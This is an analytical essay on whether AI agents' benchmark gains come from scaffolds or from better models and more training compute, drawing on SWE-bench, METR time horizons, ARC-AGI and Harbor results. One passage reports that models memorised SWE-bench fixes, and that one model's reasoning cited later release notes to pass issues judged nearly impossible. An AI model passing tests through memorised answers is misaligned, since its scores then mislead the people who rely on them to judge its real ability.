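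Ge and colleagues linked leaderboards through individual models and scaffolds, because complete agents rarely appear on more than one leaderboard, while their components do so more often. But 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. Each of these scaffolds has its ability estimated from a single pairing with one model, so the estimate also includes luck and any special fit between the two. Ge and colleagues warn that these estimates are poorly calibrated, and that scaffolds seen once with a strong model tend to get high estimates. These errors also widen the range of scaffold abilities, so the true range of model abilities could be more than twice the range of scaffold abilities.

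Claude Code illustrates how little these abilities mean outside the data that produced them, and there may be no general answer to how good it is. Ge and colleagues rank it 65th of 72 scaffolds, below Terminus-2, because they had results for it only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. But across Harbor's 54 benchmarks, Claude Code was 0.042 above Terminus-2, and on CORE-Bench it produced the 36-point gain.

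In Harbor's experiment, scaffolds are tied to companies instead of benchmarks. Only OpenAI's models ran in Codex, so Codex's lead of 0.087 over Terminus-2 is the average gain of three OpenAI models from switching to it. Anthropic's models gained 0.042 from Claude Code, and Google's gained 0.005 from Gemini CLI. It is unknown whether Codex would help a Claude model. The equation also compares models from different companies by their scores in Terminus-2, the one scaffold they share. This matters for the frontier models, whose average scores across the benchmarks can be calculated from the published effects.

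| Model | In Terminus-2 | In its company's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.665 | 0.670 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.609 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.559 | 0.646 |

These values assume that a scaffold helps all of a company's models equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 0.106 when both run in Terminus-2, but by only 0.024 when each runs in its own company's scaffold. Most customers presumably use something closer to the company scaffolds, so the ranking of frontier models in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* depends a good deal on Terminus-2, which few of them would choose.

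### The disagreement that remains

The different samples and the control for cost explain most of the conflict. Scores vary mainly with the model when the models are years apart or differ greatly in size, but the scaffold can matter as much or more among the best models available at one time. The wider range is more relevant to a forecast covering decades, which favours the third premise.

But only the leaderboards used by Ge and colleagues come close to also comparing scaffolds that are years apart. The oldest models on them probably ran mostly in the oldest scaffolds. If so, the data can't fully separate how much of the improvement since GPT-3.5 came from models and how much from scaffolds, and the estimate that models have twice the range of scaffolds is rough.

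The studies also differ on whether models and scaffolds interact. Ge and colleagues' equation has no interaction term, so a good scaffold adds the same amount of ability to every model. The researchers tested it on pairings of model and scaffold that weren't used to fit it. They measured its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified the AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.949 for a version fitted to all the results. Results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard look much less consistent across scaffolds. When Gundlach and colleagues compared GAIA rankings in the generalist scaffold and a specialist one, any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order, where 50% would mean the rankings were unrelated.

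These findings are compatible. Ge and colleagues' data contain very weak and very strong models on very easy and very hard tasks, so an equation can predict most outcomes without getting small differences right. Predicting each task's average success rate, with no information about the agent, already gave an AUC of 0.852. Interactions of a few points would barely lower the AUC, but they could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

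For the same reason, the leaderboards provide very little evidence about whether a scaffold could make up for a weaker model. Ge and colleagues tried several ways of combining model and scaffold ability. Adding them, which lets a good enough scaffold compensate for any model, reached an AUC of 0.939 on held-out results from SWE-bench Verified. Taking the lower of the two, which makes the worse one a strict bottleneck, reached 0.937. The two methods fit almost equally well, but the forecast depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

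It is also unclear whether to credit the model or the scaffold when the two suit each other. Gundlach and colleagues, like the CORE-Bench team, suggest that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code, and add that it may adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. They can't confirm this, but the results on Harbor's 82 hard tasks are consistent with it. Compared with their results in Terminus-2, all three models that ran in their own companies' scaffolds did better there, and the six that ran in another company's scaffold did slightly worse on average. But those three were also the strongest models, and strong models may simply make better use of an elaborate scaffold. If training is the reason, one could attribute the gain to the model, because it took post-training, or to the scaffold, because the gain disappears in a different one.

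### Whether recovery from errors belongs to the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for thinking that the scaffold matters more on long tasks. They borrow it from control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to stay on course. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's output depends only on the context that the scaffold gives it.
2. The model keeps no memory between calls, apart from what the scaffold puts back into that context.
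3. Any correction after an error must therefore pass through the scaffold.
4. So the ability to recover from errors belongs to the scaffold. A better model makes fewer errors, but the response to an error "does not improve when the model is upgraded".

They describe three ways a scaffold can fail at this. The agent can stop getting closer to its goal, relevant information can drop out of the context, or too many steps can pass between the scaffold detecting a problem and the model receiving a correction.

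The first three steps are correct for an ordinary agent, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. If a test fails and the scaffold passes on the error message, the response still depends on the model. One model may find the bug while another repeats the same command. A model with command-line access can also create its own feedback by writing and running a test. Even the minimal scaffold, which has no recovery policy, solved more than half of the issues, and the models almost certainly had to correct some mistakes along the way.

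Zhang and colleagues' logs contain evidence for a weaker version of the claim. In the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier information, or broke something else while finishing. The improved scaffold reduced these problems by keeping the context short and the error messages clear. The full scaffold also flagged failed edits and useless test commands that the improved one had missed. The same models thus recovered from more errors when the scaffold reported them.

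Harbor's failure analysis is a partly independent test. Two people labelled 200 failed runs by frontier models on hard tasks, using 12 kinds of failure. The team then had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 6,028 runs from 45 benchmarks. Its agreement with the human labels was only moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that failed hidden tests were the most common failures for every model in both of its scaffolds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* attributes these failures to a "capability gap" in the models. If recovery depended entirely on the scaffold, one would expect quite different kinds of failure in different scaffolds.

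That label may be too confident for the failures on hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step checking caught some patches that fixed one thing and broke another, so the scaffold can be partly responsible for these failures. People who read Harbor's transcripts also noticed that scaffolds differed in how they let agents recover from mistakes. Codex and Claude Code let the agent keep revising its work, while Terminus-2 moves it through planning, execution and completion with no built-in step for checking and correcting. GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

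Both the scaffold and the model seem to affect how often runs time out on the 82 hard tasks. When the Harbor team compared the same tasks across scaffolds, the product scaffolds reduced the share of runs that timed out from 42% to 26%, probably in part because Terminus-2 has no built-in way to view images or search the web. The six weaker models timed out in 36.7% of their runs, compared with 18.7% for the three stronger ones. On easy tasks in the main experiment, frontier models used 42% as many tokens as the others. Transcripts suggested that the weaker models wasted tokens on misread instructions, repeated tool calls and unnecessary checks.

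Zhang and colleagues could reply that stronger models merely run into problems less often, which is consistent with their argument. Timeouts and final failures can't rule this out, because they don't show how often an agent made an error and then fixed it. They propose a measure that would, the share of detected problems from which an agent recovers within a given number of steps, but they didn't calculate it for their own experiment.

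Giving different models the same planted error avoids the difficulty, because they all start from the same problem. When Sinha and colleagues did this with running sums, models trained to reason before answering coped with the errors without a better scaffold. Nobody seems to have run this test with both a minimal and a full scaffold on software issues, where the scaffold would have more opportunity to help.

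## Whether scores rise over time because models improve

Part of the argument's third premise is that agents' scores rise over time mainly because new base models replace old ones. Leaderboard scores alone can't show whether this is true, because developers usually put a new model into a new scaffold and publish the combined result. Separating the effects of the model and the scaffold requires cases in which a new model ran in an old scaffold or an old model ran in a new one. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, has a few of each.

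### The first year of SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. The model receives an issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, or set of code changes. It succeeds if the project's tests then pass. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the human fixes edited about 33 lines on average.

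The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues. A keyword search picked out files that resembled the issue, a script put up to 13,000 tokens of them into the prompt, and the model wrote one patch. With that token limit, the search missed every file that needed editing in about 65% of issues. The score is a poor measure of Claude 2 as an agent because the model could not open other files or run tests.

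Jimenez and colleagues also gave Claude 2 the files that the human fixes had changed, and it solved 4.8% of issues. When they cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, it solved 5.9%. Better context tripled the score without changing the model, but Claude 2 still failed on 94% of issues when the prompt narrowed the code to the area that needed editing.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) put newer models in a loop with commands designed for them. The agent could search the project, view 100 lines of a file at a time and replace a range of lines, and the scaffold rejected edits that broke the syntax. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the issues with the retrieval script and 12.47% in SWE-agent. Claude 3 Opus went from 3.79% to 10.46%, so it did better than GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval but worse in SWE-agent.

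On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained issues, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% with retrieval, 11.00% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18.00% in SWE-agent. Slightly more than half of the improvement therefore came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest came from SWE-agent's special commands. Some of those commands were easy to design badly. One version of the search tool showed matches one at a time, and the agents kept requesting the next match until they had seen them all. The score with that tool was 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool.

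OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with CodeR, a scaffold that divides the work among several agents. That is a tenfold difference with the same model. CodeR also cost more, at $3.34 per issue compared with $0.13 for retrieval, according to *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024). Some of the gain therefore came from using more inference compute.

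Changing the model raised scores much less than changing the scaffold during this period. With retrieval, replacing Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus added less than 2 points on the full benchmark. In SWE-agent, replacing GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the Lite score from 18% to 23%. At least in these comparisons, most of the improvement in SWE-bench's first year came from better scaffolds rather than better models, although the starting point was a script with which a model could hardly succeed.

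For many other entries, the cause of the improvement cannot be identified. AutoCodeRover scored 19.00% on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4, and its second version scored 30.67% with GPT-4o, so the developers had changed both the agent and the model. By August 2024 the best score on Lite was 43%, but most of the commercial systems near the top of Xia and colleagues' comparison had undisclosed models.

### Simpler scaffolds with better models

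Xia and colleagues doubted that fixing software issues required an agent. Their program, Agentless, takes GPT-4o through a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting it choose what to do next. The model narrows the project down to a few files, then to functions, then to places to edit. It writes patches for those places, and the program chooses one of them. Agentless solved 32.00% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue, a higher share than any open-source agent had solved at the time.

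Agentless has a simple control flow, but it samples heavily. For each issue it generates 40 patches and up to 40 small tests meant to reproduce the bug. It discards the patches that do worst on the project's existing tests, prefers those that pass the new test, and takes a majority vote among the rest. The new tests were unreliable: the program produced one for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of these passed on the human fix. The result is better evidence that GPT-4o was bad at choosing its own next step in 2024 than that scaffolding had stopped mattering.

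Later that year, Anthropic took the opposite approach and left nearly every decision to the model. Its scaffold consisted of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and the model kept working until it decided to stop or filled its context window. With this scaffold, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-checked issues, compared with the previous best of 45%.

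Both the model and the scaffold changed between the 45% and 49% results. But Anthropic also ran older models in the same scaffold, which gives much better evidence of the model's effect. *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 22%, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% and the upgraded one 49%. All three models came out in 2024. Anthropic read through the attempts and found that the newest model corrected itself more often and was less likely to repeat the same mistake. However, Anthropic had optimised the scaffold for that model, which may have put the older two at a disadvantage.

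Two groups with no model of their own to promote also compared models in a fixed scaffold. Vals AI's *SWE-bench* page, from August 2025, lists GPT-4o at 27.2% and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 at 49.8% in the same version of SWE-agent. METR used runs from Epoch AI's collection that covered five models in a single scaffold, on 95 issues from three of the projects. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about 15 months later, passed on 63.

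| Scaffold, held fixed | Older model | Newer model | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and one patch | Claude 2: 2.0% | Claude 3 Opus: 3.8% | Full set |
| SWE-agent, 2024 | GPT-4: 18% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 23% | Lite |
| Anthropic's two-tool agent | Claude 3 Opus: 22% | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 49% | Verified |
| SWE-agent, 2025 | GPT-4o: 27% | o3: 50% | Verified |
| The scaffold of the runs METR used | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 32% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 66% | 95 from Verified |

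The gains from new models in the last three rows are all over 20 points. Gains from new scaffolds over the same period were mostly smaller. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2%, and that GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless. They still conclude that a score reflects the scaffold as much as the model.

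Brand and Denain's strongest example is DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. They had noticed that some models often failed to call their tools at all. Such a model gains a lot from any scaffold that doesn't require tool calls, such as Agentless. The gap probably reflects a mismatch between the model and the tools more than how much a working scaffold can still improve.

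The team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent then went further than Anthropic and removed the editing tool. Their mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Each step appends the model's output and the result of its command to a single history. The main part of the agent has fewer than 100 lines of code (SWE-bench, 2025). In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, according to SWE-bench's news page. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both above 96%.

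The scaffold changed somewhat between those two dates. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 1 looked for commands in the model's text, while version 2 has the model call the command line through a formal interface. But the developers say they don't tune the scaffold to raise scores, and a change like that seems unlikely to have eliminated nine-tenths of the failures.

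### A rough division of the gain

These results allow a crude estimate of how much of the total rise came from scaffolds. The nearest early equivalent of mini-SWE-agent is Yang and colleagues' command-line loop. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.7% with retrieval and 11% in that loop. Opus 5 scores 97% in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The two subsets seem about equally hard, since GPT-4o in Agentless scored 32.0% on one and 33.2% on the other. If they are, the loop contributed about 8 points of the 94-point rise from 2.7% to 97%, and better models contributed the other 86.

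This calculation may understate the scaffolds' contribution, since CodeR got GPT-4 to 28.3%. Using that score, scaffolds contributed about 26 points, or 27% of the rise. On the logit scale that Gundlach and colleagues used, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, the scaffolds' share is 21% with the plain loop and 38% with CodeR. Models therefore account for most of the rise in every version of the calculation, but their exact share depends on the choice of scaffold and scale, which the data don't determine.

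All of these versions assume that CodeR was close to the best that anyone could do with GPT-4. The true limit could be higher, because developers stopped trying once better models came out. The best available check is GPT-4o's score in the 2025 version of SWE-agent. It scored 27.2%, below the 33.2% it had reached in 2024, despite another year of work on scaffolds. But Vals AI chose SWE-agent to compare models evenly, not to get the highest possible score from GPT-4o.

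The opposite test, running a recent model in the 2023 retrieval script, would show how much of the progress remains without any loop. It would be inexpensive to run but slightly unfair, for the same reason that it was unfair to Claude 2.

An experiment from the later period suggests that elaborate tools had stopped mattering much on this benchmark. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes removing all the advanced tools from the company's coding agent, so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could only run commands and read, write and edit files. The score changed very little. Verdent's explanation is that the benchmark is insensitive to advanced tools. The company sells those tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but it may be right, because SWE-bench Verified consists mainly of small repairs. Brand and Denain note that the human reviewers expected about 90% of them to take an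 experienced engineer less than an hour.

### Scores that rose without a better agent

Part of the rise from 1.96% in 2023 to 49% in late 2024 came from a change of test rather than from better models or scaffolds. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 after reviewers rejected 68% of the 1,699 original issues they examined, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could fail a correct solution. GPT-4o in Agentless scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on the verified subset.

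Claude 3 Opus scored 10.46% in SWE-agent on the full benchmark and 22% in Anthropic's scaffold on the verified subset. The switch to the verified subset probably explains this increase, rather than a better scaffold, since the score again roughly doubled.

Epoch AI's own results have a similar break. On February 12, 2026, it upgraded the scaffold, the computing environment and the token limits of its tests. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that performance improved "significantly" when it reran key models. The scaffold is still a simple loop, with one tool for commands and two for editing. Because all three changes came together, the improvement can't be attributed to the scaffold in particular. A failed installation or a low token limit can also make an agent fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. A chart joining Epoch AI's results from before and after that date would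 make gains from the setup look like gains from new models. Epoch AI leaves the older results out of its default chart for this or a similar reason.

Eleven days later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

First, many of the tests were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 issues that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name will fail.

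That makes about 82 faulty issues, or 16% of the 500. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated a rate between 5% and 10%. If no agent could pass the faulty tests honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84% on OpenAI's count and between 90% and 95% on the earlier estimate. Opus 5 scored 97%, which is above both. Assuming that Vals AI used all 500 issues with the original tests, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the issues that OpenAI considered "extremely difficult or impossible". The audit may have been too strict, with strong models able to guess what an unstated test requires, or the models may have seen the answers.

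OpenAI's second reason was that the issues and their fixes are public, so they end up in training data. To test what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per issue. All three could reproduce the human fix or specific wording for at least some issues, and Gemini 3 Flash did so given only an issue's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the release notes of a later version of the software.

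Contamination complicates the claim that model improvement raises scores, because holding the scaffold fixed doesn't remove it. Anything a model has memorised from a benchmark is in its weights, so the resulting gain shows up as an improvement in the model in every fixed-scaffold comparison. That is correct in a narrow sense, but a forecaster wants to know whether models are getting better at work they haven't seen.

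OpenAI didn't estimate how much contamination raised scores, so its evidence doesn't fully support its claim that improvements "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real ability. The claim is most plausible for small gains near the top, such as the best score's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, and much less plausible for earlier gains. Jimenez and colleagues compared issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, but scores were only a few per cent, so any difference would have been small. Memorised fixes also can't easily explain why the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16 points higher than a model with the same name from a few months earlier.

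METR also tested the gains by asking four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 patches as they would any other contribution, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, after METR adjusted for the fact that they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. The acceptance rate still rose with newer models. It seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

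Newer models produced more patches that a maintainer would accept, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of the tests. METR also thought better prompting could fix many of the rejected patches, since some merely ignored the project's style. That gain would come from scaffolding, and the benchmark's own tests wouldn't detect it.

### Old models on METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons provide a second record, based on tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 320 minutes, both at a 50% success rate. That is a 91-fold increase.

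METR's figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a plain ReAct loop, so the model didn't need an elaborate scaffold to reach it. GPT-4 presumably also ran in one of METR's general scaffolds rather than anything like AutoGPT. If so, the series comes close to the old-model test, because the 2023 model had a working scaffold and still managed only tasks of a few minutes.

The calculation for long tasks gives a sense of how good a scaffold would have to be to close the gap. When errors are rare, independent and equally likely at every step, a scaffold that corrects a fraction $d$ of them multiplies the length of task that the agent can complete by about

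$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

The scaffold would have to correct 98.9% of the errors to multiply the length by 91. Real errors aren't independent, so the exact figure means little, but the scaffold would still have to be extraordinary.

In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical method, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Reducing Opus 4.5's estimate by the full 20% leaves 256 minutes, still 73 times GPT-4's horizon. A more serious limit is that METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". The series therefore can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare, or how much a better scaffold would help them.

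The test is also asymmetric because METR designs its general scaffolds with current models in mind. A scaffold that suits Opus 4.5 might suit GPT-4 badly, the reverse of what may have happened with CORE-Agent. A fair test would use the scaffold that works best for the old model, but few people have any reason to build one.

### Absorption

If a developer builds a scaffold that raises the score, and a year later a new model reaches the same score without it, the model can be said to have absorbed the scaffold's gain. The team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent put a lot of effort into special tools and interfaces for SWE-agent in 2024, but writes in the documentation for mini-SWE-agent that with more capable models "a lot of this is not needed at all to build a useful agent".

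OpenAI's work on programming contests is a clear case because the company built both the scaffold and the model that replaced it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training in programming, which competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics using a strategy that engineers had designed by hand. The model generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and the scaffold grouped the programs that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups, and chose up to 50 programs to submit. This earned 213 points. Submitting 50 of the programs at random would have earned about 156, so the strategy added about 57.

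OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, enough for a gold medal, without a hand-built strategy for grouping and ranking programs. OpenAI noticed that o3 sometimes wrote a slow but simple solution and used it to check the output of a faster one. It did this as part of its own reasoning, whereas the old scaffold had done something similar from outside the model.

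But o3 won after OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The new model did the elaborate part of the scaffold's work itself, but OpenAI still used repeated sampling. A score for o3 with one submission per problem would better measure the model alone.

A newer model overtook a scaffold sooner on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Around the start of 2026, the developer Johan Land reached 72.9%, at about $39 per puzzle, with a scaffold that combined many attempts and several solving methods and relied mainly on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 by itself had scored about 53%, so the scaffold added roughly 20 points. In February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% at about a dollar per puzzle.

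Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already passed Land's score a week earlier, with 84.6%. Leaderboards list it as a model, but Google describes it as exploring many hypotheses in parallel, as a scaffold like Land's does, so its score doesn't show that a model alone beat the scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better example, but it comes from a different company than GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from it how much of the scaffold's gain a direct successor to GPT-5.2 would have achieved on its own at that point.

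In both episodes, the scaffold's lead lasted less than a year. This matters for the forecast, because it puts a rough price on the scaffold. At the rates in Cotra's report, a tenfold gain every two and a half years, a lead of six months is equivalent to multiplying training compute by

$$10^{0.5/2.5} \approx 1.6$$

Progress has been faster than those rates. Using faster rates would raise the figure, but it would still be much too small to shift the forecast by several years. The estimate also assumes that the later model's advantage came from the trends Cotra tracks. If developers trained the model to do what the old scaffold did, the scaffold contributed to that advantage too.

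These examples also have a selection bias. People write about these scaffolds because a model overtook them, and since benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, a model will almost inevitably do so eventually. Once models score 97%, every past scaffold's gain appears to have been absorbed, even if the scaffold would still help on harder tasks.

Google's AI co-mathematician, a scaffold for research in mathematics, scored 48% in 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. Working out how much of the 48% came from the scaffold would also require the score of the co-mathematician's underlying model on its own. Without it, the results show that a later model did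 far better than an earlier agent, but not that the model absorbed any gain from the scaffold.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a cleaner comparison because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests every company's models in a standard scaffold. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Since the scaffold favours no company, nearly all of that rise must come from the models.

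On the same day, ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a second scaffold, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context over a long game, and it scored 99.9%. Changing the scaffold added 37 points to the score of the strongest model available, more than Opus 5's entire score in July. On other benchmarks, new models had made old scaffolds unnecessary, but here GPT-6 Astra still gained a lot from a new one. A later model may well reach 99.9% in the standard scaffold, and people will then say that the model has made the second scaffold unnecessary. Until then, whether the agent can do the task depends on the scaffold.

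It would be useful to test Opus 4.6 with the same kind of context management. If its score stayed near zero, the scaffold would only be bringing out an ability the stronger model already had. If it rose to 30%, a scaffold would have produced the same gain as four months of new models.

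## Whether better models mean more training compute

On SWE-bench and METR's tasks, new models produced most of the rise in agents' scores. This alone doesn't justify forecasting training compute, because a developer can often improve a model without a bigger training run. The argument's fourth premise, that better base models require more training compute, needs separate evidence.

A developer can improve an agent without changing the scaffold in four ways. It can pretrain a larger model or use more data. It can find better algorithms or cleaner data, which get more out of the same compute. It can add reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Or it can keep the weights fixed and let the agent use more inference compute on each task. Forecasters often combine training compute $C$ and better methods into "effective compute", $A \times C$, where one FLOP with the better methods achieves as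 much as $A$ FLOPs with some older method.

### Predicting agent scores from general ability

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a link between compute and performance that would hold across different companies' models. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained-only models from 21 families (the three sizes of Llama 2 are one family) on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages along which the models differ most, showed that one such average explained nearly 80% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues treat it as a measure of general ability, $S$. Within each family, it rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

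$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families, so the same compute produces more ability in some than in others.

To predict agent scores, they fitted S-shaped curves relating the three most important averages to results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They left the top 10% of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, out of the fit. The curves accurately predicted these models' scores, even though the models used in the fit were much weaker. Programming ability had a large weight on both benchmarks.

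This is good evidence that an agent's score depends on its model's general ability, but we can learn little from it about compute. The training compute of GPT-4 and Claude 2 was not public, so Ruan and colleagues predicted agent scores from ordinary test scores instead. On tasks where they could compare the two predictors, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, raw training compute was much worse than the ability scores. They published their curves for those tasks in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

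### Forecasts for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to forecast the best benchmark score at a future date. Each method starts from either pretraining compute or release date, and predicts the score either directly or by first predicting a general measure of ability. That measure is either the main component from a method like Ruan and colleagues', or a rating based on people's votes between two chatbots' answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. The table gives the typical error for the best models, where scores run from 0 to 1.

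| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the chatbot rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the main component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two most accurate methods start from the release date. This seems to count against the fourth premise, but it isn't surprising, because the date also reflects better algorithms, and the compute figures leave out post-training. The errors are also noisy because the test had few frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models instead of just the best, compute gave a lower error than the date (0.102 against 0.146), presumably because companies keep releasing small models.

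They then forecast SWE-bench Verified scores by using the date to predict the chatbot rating and the rating to predict the score. One forecast used 17 models in their own simple scaffold, and the other added the best public results with any scaffold. The difference between scaffolds was large at the time, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best one.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for January 2026 of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one. The higher forecast was a little too optimistic, since the best reported score that February was 80.9%. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post from May, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6%, which would make the forecast a few months early. The lower forecast was far too pessimistic, since mini-SWE-agent, which is simpler than their scaffold, had already reached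 65% by July 2025. They expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% in January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% with mini-SWE-agent by September 2026.

The method in effect assumed that simple scaffolds would stay about two years behind elaborate ones, but newer models closed that gap. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen, because nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and OpenAI had just begun training models to reason at length.

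### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known counterexample to the premise that better models mean more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. These are outside estimates and the exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

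Epoch AI's explanation is that developers found much better ways to do post-training around September 2024. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It illustrates the change with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

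Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark. If the estimate is close, the saving was a big jump by the standards of Cotra's report. At her rate, with the required computation halving every two to three years, a tenfold saving would take about seven to ten years.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* goes further and says that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of OpenAI's progress. This is also an outsider's account, but it is at least plausible, since METR's 2024 experiment found a large gain from post-training on a single pretrained model.

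None of this shows that pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted from its extra pretraining compute. Developers had found other parts of training where gains took less compute.

Epoch AI also expects the exception to be temporary. Post-training used such a small share of training compute that developers could multiply it many times without increasing the total much. By one estimate, they could increase it tenfold every four months. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, further growth at that rate would require much more total compute, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Testing that prediction would require a reliable compute figure for GPT-6 Astra.

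### What reinforcement learning costs

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, gives an unusually detailed account of reinforcement learning for agents. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. The software picks 1,568 tasks, such as repairing a program, and the model attempts each one 16 times in a sandbox, using tools through a scaffold.
2. Automatic tests or other models grade the attempts.
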